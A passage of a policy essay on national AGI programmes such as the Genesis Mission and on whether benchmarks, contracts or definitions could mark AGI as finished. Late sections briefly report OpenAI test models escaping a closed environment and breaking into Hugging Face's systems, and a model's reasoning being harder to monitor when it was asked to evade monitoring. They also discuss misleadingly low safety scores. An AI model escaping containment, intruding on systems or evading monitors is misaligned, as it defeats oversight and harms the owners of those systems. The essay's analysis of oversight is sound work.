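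These seven objectives look much more like the National Cancer Act than like Kennedy's sentence. None has a number or a date, and an official could spend money on any of them for decades without finishing. The Act was a little more exact, since it called for at least fifteen cancer centres. Chessen and Martell were writing an essay, and a bill might have included such figures. But a longer list of provisions would not have helped managers decide what to give up when money ran short. Kennedy's deadline gave George Mueller a reason to cancel test flights. Someone running the AGI programme would have no similar reason to choose power stations over safety research.

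Chessen and Martell mostly admired Apollo's by-products, such as spin-off technology, school programmes and scholarships. Martell's mother earned a mathematics degree in 1962 with an Apollo-related scholarship. Kennedy would not have paid for Apollo for those reasons.

Chessen and Martell list personalised education among their "concrete" uses for AI, although Nelson used schooling as an example of a problem unlike a Moon landing. AI might yet provide the reliable teaching method that he found missing. Chessen and Martell did not say how much better children would have to read for the programme to count as a success.

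The programmes' goals are vague for a good reason. If AGI is useful in almost every field, as their proponents argue, a single goal would push the work towards whichever use the planners happened to name. This supports funding a broad, continuing effort, but it weakens the comparison with Apollo, which had a single goal and met it.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025. His order creating it, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025), published the same day, said the legacy of Apollo had inspired the mission.

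The order tells the Energy Secretary to build a platform that links the government's supercomputers, scientific data and AI tools. Researchers are to use it to train AI models on federal data and run AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of their work. The purpose is better science, and AGI does not appear in the order. Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who directs the mission, complained in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* that coverage focused too much on AI. He said people did not appreciate that it was "AI for something".

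The order sets verifiable deadlines for the platform. The secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 national challenges in science and technology, and 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to "seek to demonstrate an initial operating capability" on at least one of them. The government published 26 challenges in February, and in July the department showed the platform to a full hall in Washington. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*, the audience saw a pre-recorded video, which slightly disappointed some of them. On a strict reading, the department would meet the deadline only once a team had used the platform on one of the challenges.

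The mission's main goal is to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade", as the Department of Energy (2025) announced on the day of the order. The order contains only a promise to "multiply the return" on public spending on research. The department's *Genesis Mission* website replaces "science and engineering" with "research and innovation". In November 2026 Gil told an audience in Chicago that the country spends $1 trillion a year on research and development, and that the ultimate goal was to double the productivity and impact of that money, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*.

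### Doubling what?

Doubling in ten years means growing by about 7 per cent a year. An official checking in 2030 whether the mission was on schedule would need a unit of measurement and a figure for 2025, and none of these statements includes either.

Productivity and impact can also change independently. If AI agents allow a laboratory to publish 40 papers a year instead of 20 with the same staff, its productivity, measured in papers, doubles. Its impact doesn't change if nobody can use the extra 20. If the laboratory still publishes 20 papers but one of them leads to a cheap new battery, its impact rises greatly.

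AI also makes the usual counts less reliable. In *The Industrialization of Research*, which discusses Genesis, Emmanuel Jeannot (2026) of Inria, the French computer science institute, warns that a flood of machine-generated work could overwhelm peer review. If so, the mission might raise the number of publications while making it harder to tell which are any good. Von Eschenbach's count of cancer papers was a poor proxy in 2003, and a similar count would be a worse one for a programme whose tools can write papers.

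Of earlier goals, the Genesis goal is closest to that of Biden's 2016 Moonshot, which also aimed to double the pace of progress without a unit for measuring it. The Genesis goal has a later deadline and covers all American research, most of which companies fund and carry out themselves. Like the National Cancer Institute in 1984, the Energy Department has promised a result that depends largely on people it does not employ.

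Gil does not seem to want one decisive test. In January 2026 he said that the department would deliver results "on an ongoing basis" rather than disappear for three years and then announce "Here it is", according to FedScoop's *Energy official says agency will deliver Genesis Mission goals*. MeriTalk noted that he and the directors of two national laboratories had resisted defining success by a single outcome. An executive from Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a participating company, said at the same event that "progress should remain the measure of success". This is a sensible way to run a shared research facility, which should produce something useful every month, but it allows almost any year to count as a success.

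Under the order, the Energy Secretary both runs the mission and reports to the president each year on whether it is working. The report covers the platform, its users, its partnerships and its results, including "measurable scientific advances, publications, and prototype technologies". The secretary also revises the list of challenges every year to suit the administration's priorities, so the list has no fixed end. It had grown from 26 challenges to 33 by July 2026, and the additions included faster design of weapons components.

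*Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, published by the Washington think tank IFP, recommends that the department choose challenges with quantifiable outcomes, and that Congress insist on concrete goals and then support them. The department could start with Gil's statement in Chicago that scientists should never have to hold back for lack of computing power. It could publish how long research teams wait for a supercomputer and promise to cut the wait to a week. That target would be modest, but the department controls the wait, as the genome project's laboratories controlled the price of reading a base.

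### The money by November 2026

The Genesis Mission's budget is hard to total because much of the money comes from outside the Energy Department. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* reported in July that 20 federal agencies had together committed more than $5 billion. The Defense Department alone planned to contribute more than $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027. Companies have promised another $2.5 billion, mainly as computing and access to their AI models.

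The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, but both chambers of Congress refused, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. A Senate draft in November allowed up to about $467.8 million for related work in three of the department's offices, about a sixteenth of the National Cancer Institute's appropriation for 2026. Congress had still not settled the amount, and the department was working under a temporary funding law that would expire on 11 December.

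Gil told FedScoop that funding limited the mission's impact, and that it was "a decade-long endeavor" that could not succeed at the intended scale unless Congress made the mission its own. But he had the same difficulty as the cancer institute's directors when they asked for more money. Without a measure of scientific productivity, he cannot say how much later it will double if he gets $468 million instead of $1.2 billion. A clearer goal might not have changed the result, since Congress may have had other priorities.

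He has been more successful at spreading the money. By November the mission had received over 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects, with teams in all 50 states. Its consortium of outside partners had grown from about 40 organisations in July to around 70. Black Engineer's *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE's Genesis Mission* reports that the mission publicised these numbers on its first anniversary, along with a new fellowship for doctoral students. The numbers measure participants and resources rather than discoveries, which would be a lot to expect after one year. Such wide participation may matter more for the mission's survival, as the spread of cancer centres may have done for the cancer institute.

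Jeannot describes Genesis as mainly a geopolitical decision, meant to keep the United States ahead of China, and thinks its timetable follows national security more than the needs of science. If he is right, officials may judge it more by whether China seems to be catching up than by whether research productivity has doubled.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* reports that the order also calls for a proposed federal definition of the new term, so the government adopted the term before defining it.

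Leading technology companies also joined a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, where they "confirmed their responsibilities to the American People", according to a post by Trump quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. In describing the accord, Trump names no system that the companies must build and no date.

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force is to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to improve the lives of all Americans. By saying "continues", Trump implied that the country already leads, so the force's goal is to keep that lead, which has no point of completion. Clayton's remark that "the risk of not being first is high" is hard to reconcile with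 this, unless he meant first to reach some further point that he did not name.

The force's assignment is much narrower. Financial Express reported that it would not work as a research laboratory and that it had 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role. Under its charter, it is also to review how the government learns of hacks and other incidents and suggest improvements under existing law, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. The force reports to the president and his chief of staff. The public will be able to see whether the report arrives on time, but that will not show whether America leads in AI.

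### A project with rules for stopping

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse considers what should happen if the government took over AGI development and put it into a single project. She takes no position on whether it should. Because nobody knows how hard it will be to control systems more intelligent than people, she proposes that the project's first priority be to find out. Its leaders would keep the option of giving up the race if the evidence showed that they could not build AGI safely.

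Technical teams would report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities, and whenever *effective compute* grew by a set factor. Effective compute is the amount of computing used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. In 2025 OpenAI's own rules called for new tests at every twofold increase, Anthropic's at every fourfold and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold. Under these rules, a sixteenfold increase between two generations of a model would lead to four rounds of tests at OpenAI, two at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind.

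Work would have to stop above a certain level of risk. Hastings-Woodhouse wants reports to be required well below that level, so that leaders have time to react. At set checkpoints, the staff would have to make a positive case that continuing was safe. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could refuse permission to train a new model.

Neither the virus programme nor the Manhattan Project had stopping rules like these. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the project to plan from the start for the period after AGI. Its leaders would need a way to use their advantage without violence while respecting rival countries' sovereignty. She thinks this may be impossible, in which case they should put diplomacy first. Her plan includes research on how to verify an international agreement to limit AI, for example through controls built into computer chips.

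The thresholds have no values yet, which is the plan's weak point. Hastings-Woodhouse found that the companies' own thresholds were often poorly defined, and she wants the project to set cautious ones while researchers develop better tests. A board might also find it hard to use its power. A government that had set up the project to beat China would be under great pressure to treat an ambiguous test result as permission to continue, and a threshold with no number would make that easier.

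| Proposal or programme | Stated goal | Money | Deadline | Who would judge | How it would end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2024 | Race to and acquire AGI | Not stated | None | Not stated | Not stated |
| Chessen and Martell, 2025 | Trustworthy AGI that benefits Americans | Not stated | None | Not stated | Not stated |
| Genesis Mission, 2025 | Double the productivity and impact of American science | Over $5 billion from agencies, $2.5 billion from companies | About 2035 | The president, from the Energy Secretary's reports | Not stated |
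| Super Intelligence Force, 2026 | Keep America in the lead | Not stated | February 2027, for a report | The president | Not stated |
| Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025 | Build AGI only if it proves safe | Not stated | None | A board with powers from Congress | A planned use of AGI, or a halt |

### What Apollo-scale money would buy

Chessen and Martell calculate that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took a share of national income that would be worth about $100 billion a year today. Genesis would total about $7.5 billion even if the agencies and companies provided in a single year everything they have promised.

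A government that spent $100 billion a year on AGI would put much of it into computing. Chessen and Martell thought in 2025 that training one leading model might cost as much as $100 billion by 2027. At that price, a year of Apollo-scale spending would pay for one model. Hastings-Woodhouse cites forecasts that by 2030 developers could train a model with 10,000 times the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-4, its leading model of 2023.

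Neither figure shows how much computing AGI needs. The Manhattan Project's planners could work out the size of their plants from the weight of a bomb, but nobody can yet do a similar calculation for AGI. Strategic Computing's planners tried to calculate the computing their self-driving vehicle would need in 1983, but faster computers did not give researchers a vision system that worked on every road.

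## Could "AGI" serve as a finishing line?

Nobody can calculate how much computing AGI needs, partly because people disagree about what an AGI could do. Many definitions exist, though, and a government could put any of them into law. To work as a finishing line, a definition would have to specify what officials should look for and who decides whether AGI has been reached. The law would also need a date and a rule for what happens to the money afterwards.

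### Most of the valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found the same wording in copies of the charter going back to March 2019.

To apply this definition, someone would have to decide what counts as work. Suppose office workers earn 40 per cent of a country's wages, manual workers 35 per cent and teachers 25 per cent. A system that outperforms every office worker has covered less than half of the valuable work. If the official in charge excludes physical work, the same system has covered 40 of the remaining 65 percentage points, or 62 per cent, and the programme has met its goal.

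*AGI is not a milestone* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that the charter's definition of AGI describes the state of the world, so no one can test an AI system for it in a laboratory. Whether AI outperforms medical researchers, for example, depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients, which Narayanan and Kapoor think people should not and will not do. The list of valuable work also changes, because automating a task makes it cheaper and people move on to other tasks. The people running a programme with this goal might not know they had finished until years later.

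### The clause in the Microsoft contract

For several years, a lot of money depended on what counted as AGI. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and became its preferred partner for selling some of its "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology, so the companies needed a test for AGI.

Willison traced how the test for AGI changed. According to press reports from December 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This was more definite than the charter's test because profits can be measured. But the reported wording referred to the ability to generate those profits, so someone would have had to forecast whether the systems could do so.

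In October 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* reported that OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods would end then, or in 2030 if that came first. OpenAI would have gained from early verification and Microsoft from a delay, so both companies had good reason to want an outside panel to decide.

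Six months later, OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the test. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft's licence now runs through 2032 whatever OpenAI builds. The two companies, with billions of dollars at stake, had first replaced a profit test with a panel, and then replaced the panel with fixed dates.

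The panel might have worked. The companies may have traded the clause away for other reasons, since the new agreement also let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider. As far as public reports show, the panel never had to judge anything. Still, the contract came closer to a usable finishing line than any other definition of AGI, because it specified what kind of judge would decide and what would happen to the money.

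### An examination for machines

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, produced the most detailed test for AGI, which they define as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They rejected profit as a measure because narrow technologies such as the iPhone can also generate billions of dollars. Instead they divided a leading psychological theory of human intelligence into ten abilities, including mathematics, reasoning, vision, speed and storing new long-term memories.

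Each ability is worth 10 points, and a score of 100 means AGI. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. Both scored zero for storing new memories, so neither could recall a film a user had shown it the weekend before.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objected to the equal weights. A system could earn 9 points for speed while remembering nothing from one session to the next, and he doubted that anyone could call such a system generally intelligent. GPT-5 earned 57 of the 90 points available outside memory storage. If storage were worth 20 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 80, its score would fall to about 51.

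But the weights don't matter at the finishing line, because a system can score 100 only with full marks for every ability. Reynolds's objection matters to someone measuring progress, or to an official tempted to settle for 90. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly warned that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommended publishing all ten results.

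Hendrycks and colleagues let anyone do the grading, using the best tests available at the time, and advised graders to rephrase questions in case a company had trained its model on the originals. This makes the test harder to game. But if one grader gives 96 and another 100, readers must decide for themselves whose judgement is reasonable. In August 2026 their project page still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so nobody had an official score to consult when the biggest dispute over AGI began a few weeks later.

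### One model, two scores

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived.

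OpenAI claimed in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark for comparing AI systems, with a score of 99.9 per cent. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created it, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

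ARC Prize tested Astra in two ways and published both results on launch day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The tests differed in the *harness*, the software around a model that controls what it remembers and which tools it can use.

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| What the model keeps between requests | Notes it has chosen to write | Its hidden reasoning, plus a condensed version of long conversations |
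| Best score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Cost of that run | $26,098 | $18,817 |
| Lowest score at any level of reasoning effort | 17.5% | 96.7% |

If Congress had set the finishing line at 90 per cent on this benchmark, the same model on the same day would have reached it under one harness and fallen well short under the other.

Both harnesses have a reasonable justification. People playing a game remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so a test that discards a model's reasoning between requests may understate what it can do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had made this argument about the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With OpenAI's settings, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. ARC Prize wanted a minimal set-up that treats every company's model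 alike, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

ARC Prize was impressed by Astra. With the adapter, the model used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96 per cent of levels. But the foundation wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". It had said at the benchmark's launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it pointed out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. By its definition, a system that fails the games is not AGI, but one that passes may not be AGI either, so a benchmark of this kind can only show that a programme is unfinished.

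The scores in OpenAI's announcement also changed after publication. Forlini (2026) compared saved copies of the announcement in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, and The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* summarised her findings. Astra's rate of false statements on one test went from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent and back, and a competitor's score on a mathematics test went from 87.8 to 78 and then to 83. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points, and some of the changes favoured its competitors.

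Most of the people giving verdicts had something to gain. OpenAI sells the model, and Nvidia made the more than 100,000 chips that trained it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* by the consultancy Forrester. Forrester complained that the critics also kept changing their criteria. Marcus had helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, but he now referred to ten requirements from a bet, some of which Forrester thought were closer to superintelligence than to AGI.

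No public body could settle whether AGI had arrived. Brockman said the US government had reviewed Astra and asked for no changes, but according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), the review was voluntary and did not amount to approval.

### Tests that run out

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best score by any leading system was 0.50 per cent, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026). ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43 and 0.18 per cent for the two models, then the newest. By the end of July, Sol had reached 7.8 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 about 30 per cent. If a law passed in March had set the finishing line at 60 per cent, the programme would have ended in September, when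 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

The best models also score close to the maximum on older benchmarks. On ARC-AGI-2, the previous version, the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24 per cent and Astra scored 95 per cent, though the competition limited how much computing entrants could use. In OpenAI's table, five models from two companies score 97.5 per cent or more on ARC-AGI-1. Astra also scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

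But OpenAI's table also includes tests on which Astra did much worse, such as AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks, where it scored 41.4 per cent. Astra was also almost level with the model it replaced on an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. People could therefore cite ARC-AGI-3 to declare the programme finished, or the index to argue for continuing it.

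Another approach is to measure the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR, an American research group, times skilled people on a set of tasks and estimates each model's time horizon. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The unit is easy to understand, and a law could set the goal at 90 per cent success on month-long tasks.

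The measure has no natural end point, though, since no particular length of time marks the start of general intelligence. It is also expensive to extend, because someone has to find out how long people need for each new task. If a model completes every task in the set and the longest takes people two days, the testers know only that its horizon is at least two days. The result also depends on which tasks are chosen, because a model that can write software on its own for a month may not be able to manage a shop for an afternoon.

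### A deadline that depends on the definition

Kennedy's advisers could add two years to an engineers' estimate because they knew what the engineers were trying to build. An AGI programme's deadline would depend on the definition of AGI as much as on the technology. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites expert surveys in which the median forecast for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047, with a 10 per cent chance by 2027. The full automation of labour did not reach even odds until 2116, 69 years later, although the two descriptions sound almost the same because a job is a collection of tasks.

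The forecasting website Metaculus has asked when machines will reach parity with human intelligence. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, it defined parity by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. A government that based its deadline on those forecasts would be setting a date for AI systems to pass exams, which they are likely to do long before they can do every job.

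Aguilera Briones also tested how much the verdict depends on the definition of AGI, using the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. The claim held under only one of five families of definitions, the one based on task performance. It failed under three others, and the economic definitions gave no verdict without evidence that AI was replacing workers. The evidence was from 2024 and 2025, and Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so other people might get different results. Still, the test shows that better measurements alone would not settle the dispute.

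### AI that does AI research

Some people would drop AGI in favour of a narrower goal, an AI that can replace AI researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Recursive AI and define it separately from AGI, as an AI that would carry out all AI research and development and create "markedly more advanced" systems without human input.

A government could test an AI system's ability to improve its successors more directly than it could test for AGI. It could give the system six months and a fixed amount of computing power, with no human help, and compare the model it builds with one that a human team builds using the same resources. The result would matter whether or not anyone called the system AGI, because a system with this ability could make AI progress much faster.

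This test still requires someone to decide how much better counts as "markedly", which brings back the problem of benchmarks. People are also likely to hand over the work gradually, so there may be no single day on which the last researcher stops contributing. OpenAI reported that other models had played a significant role in supervising Astra's training. The test is also dangerous in a way that a Moon landing was not, because a system that passes has already produced a more capable AI with no human involvement.

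| Candidate | What would show that it is finished? | Who may judge? | Date, and what happens to the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | AI outperforms people at most valuable work | Not stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft contract, as reported for 2023 | Systems able to earn about $100 billion in profit | Not made public | No date; Microsoft loses its commercial rights |
| Microsoft contract, October 2025 | AGI, on terms the companies did not publish | An independent panel, after OpenAI declares it | 2030 at the latest for research rights; revenue sharing ends |
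| Hendrycks and colleagues | 100 points across ten abilities | Anyone | Not stated |
| ARC-AGI-3 | No score would be enough | ARC Prize, which declines to certify AGI | Not stated |
| Task length | Success on tasks of a chosen length | Whoever runs the tests | Not stated |
| Automated AI research | AI builds a markedly better AI without people | Not stated | Not stated |

### The case against AGI as a goal

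Some researchers think AGI would be a poor goal however it was defined. Martin and Halina's essay *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, from about 2019, argues that AI has no equivalent of the physics that the bomb's makers relied on, because nobody understands the principles of intelligence, and that people do not agree on how to recognise AGI. It likens AI more to the electrical grid, which grew piecemeal and had no moment of completion.

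Narayanan and Kapoor similarly contrast AGI with the bomb. An explosion is easy to observe and has an immediate effect, while AGI would not be easy to observe or have an immediate effect. Companies would still need to develop products, train workers and reorganise, which took decades with earlier technologies such as electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a company's declaration of AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to act.

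*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes six traps for researchers. The most relevant to a public programme is the "illusion of consensus", in which people use the same word and assume they share a goal. Congress agreed on the conquest of cancer in much the same way. Another trap is the "goal lottery", in which incentives or luck determine which goals researchers pursue. One of the paper's examples is the charter's emphasis on economically valuable work. The paper also warns that people who call a system "general" can put off deciding what it is for and who should benefit. It recommends replacing AGI with many specific goals, chosen with the help of the people affected.

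Blili-Hamelin and colleagues considered whether researchers should improve the definition of AGI instead. Their example was *Levels of AGI*, in which researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a series of stages similar to the levels of automation for self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin's group could not rule out that this approach would work, but they rejected it because they thought the word AGI had acquired so much hype that careful definitions would not stop people from misusing it.

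### Replies

A blurred threshold can still matter. Adulthood is real even though nobody can name the minute it begins, and the law handles this by choosing a birthday. A government could likewise adopt an imperfect test for AGI and keep to it. A legal age works because legislatures have the authority to set it and nobody can reach it early, whereas no one has similar authority over AGI and developers can train a model for the test.

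Martin and Halina's point about science is somewhat weaker now, because developers have since improved AI very quickly while still not understanding much about how it works. A programme might therefore reach AGI without first discovering the principles of intelligence. This makes AGI seem more feasible but does less to make it a good finishing line, because engineers who do not know what produces an ability will also find it hard to predict when it will appear.

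The response to Astra partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Investors showed little interest in the announcement that AGI had arrived (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*), though they may have doubted the claim or already expected it. But a narrower threshold did lead to action. OpenAI has a category for models that could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected computer systems without step-by-step human help. When its staff found that Astra might qualify, the company slowed the release for more safety tests, and it later limited the most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI was judging its own product, but its staff could make these decisions without agreeing on what intelligence is.

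Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI's power depends on what people allow it to do, so people can keep even a very capable system under control. This argument looks weaker since July 2026, when OpenAI models being tested escaped from a closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without permission. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capable of improving itself could have sudden effects, and they want an early warning system for it. They note that AGI and self-improvement might arrive in either order, so a test for AGI could not serve as that warning.

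### Where the comparison with cancer fails

The comparison with cancer fails in three ways, the first of which is speed. The cancer death rate took twenty years to start falling, whereas testers can measure a new AI model on the day of its release, and scores have sometimes risen from almost nothing to near the maximum within a year. If the AGI goal were vague, someone could plausibly declare success almost as soon as the programme began, while others said the work had hardly started.

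Private companies also lead the field. The National Cancer Institute paid for much of American cancer research, but OpenAI built Astra and declared the AGI era without a national AGI programme. If a company reached the programme's goal first, officials would have to decide whether to buy the result, close the programme or redefine the goal. The congressional commission that proposed "acquiring" AGI in 2024 did not address that decision.

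The last difference is that success itself may be dangerous, whereas nobody was afraid of curing cancer too early. Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that an American government project to race for advanced AI would carry a high risk of war and of losing control of the technology. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours building the means to halt AI development worldwide, and many researchers consider their view of the danger too pessimistic. But if they are even partly right, a finishing line is not enough, because the managers would also need to notice danger before they reached it.

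The Manhattan Project is a closer comparison, as Martin and Halina point out, because its scientists had little say in how the government used what they built.

### Designing a criterion

A programme's designers could avoid the word AGI and specify an output, such as a system that keeps the accounts of a hundred small firms for a year with fewer errors than hired accountants. Officials could check the result without a theory of intelligence. But a company might build such a system anyway, so public money would do more good if spent on outputs that companies have little reason to produce. One example is a large set of secret test problems, with a record of how well people do on them, that any government could use to examine a new model.

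A named judge would have to settle the test conditions in advance. Astra's result depended on the harness and on how much reasoning the testers allowed, so a law that specified only a benchmark and a score would have omitted conditions that affected the result. The judge should also publish every run, as ARC Prize did with its twelve, instead of only the best one. Aguilera Briones recommends asking of any definition who wrote it, who profits from it, who certifies the result and who may revise it. The companies in the Microsoft contract had a good answer to who certifies the result, but they never told the public what the panel would be certifying.

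Judges also have to stay independent. In OpenAI's announcement, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called Astra the best model the foundation had ever tested. ARC Prize still published the lower score, but a foundation that needs companies' cooperation to test new models is in a weaker position than a public body with the legal power to demand access.

Any fixed test would attract attempts to game it. Companies can train a model on questions similar to those in the test, sometimes without intending to. OpenAI was worried that Astra had already seen the software weaknesses in ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, so it built a version using weaknesses from the previous three months. Astra's score fell from 100 to 39 per cent, and Sol's fell from 78.5 to 5.5. Some of the fall may reflect harder problems, but a programme that relied on the original test would have greatly overestimated both models. The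 Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy described another method, "benchmaxxing", in which a company repeats a test under different conditions until the score improves.

Secret questions, fresh questions and fixed conditions would all help, but anyone who can replace the questions can also move the finishing line. The judge could reduce this risk by running the old and new tests side by side for a period, and by basing the new test's passing score on how well people do on it.

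Reviews would need to be frequent because scores change quickly. A ten-year review, like the one Rettig wanted for cancer, would be useless if the test could become obsolete in six months. Congress could fund the programme for two years at a time and let the funding expire unless it voted for renewal. Before each vote, the judge would report what the programme had produced and whether private companies had already produced the same results. The automatic expiry is the important part, because annual votes did not make Congress examine the cancer programme closely.

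A government project needs one test for whether it has succeeded and another for whether it has become too dangerous to continue. Hastings-Woodhouse proposed that such a project should halt above a certain level of risk, but left open how strictly to measure it. Officials who declare success too early waste money or close a useful programme, but overlooking a dangerous ability could do much more harm. They should therefore call the work finished only when a model passes under the strict common set-up, and treat the best result under any set-up as a warning. With Astra, they would have judged success by the 62.7 per cent result and risk by the 99.9 per cent result.

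A programme's managers want high scores when they are trying to finish and low ones when a high score would force them to stop. They could test a model with a poor harness, or for too short a time, and report that it was safe. The model might also contribute to a misleadingly low score, since OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's in tests where it was asked to evade monitoring. The judge would need the power to run its own tests with the best available tools, and to stop the work without the managers' agreement.
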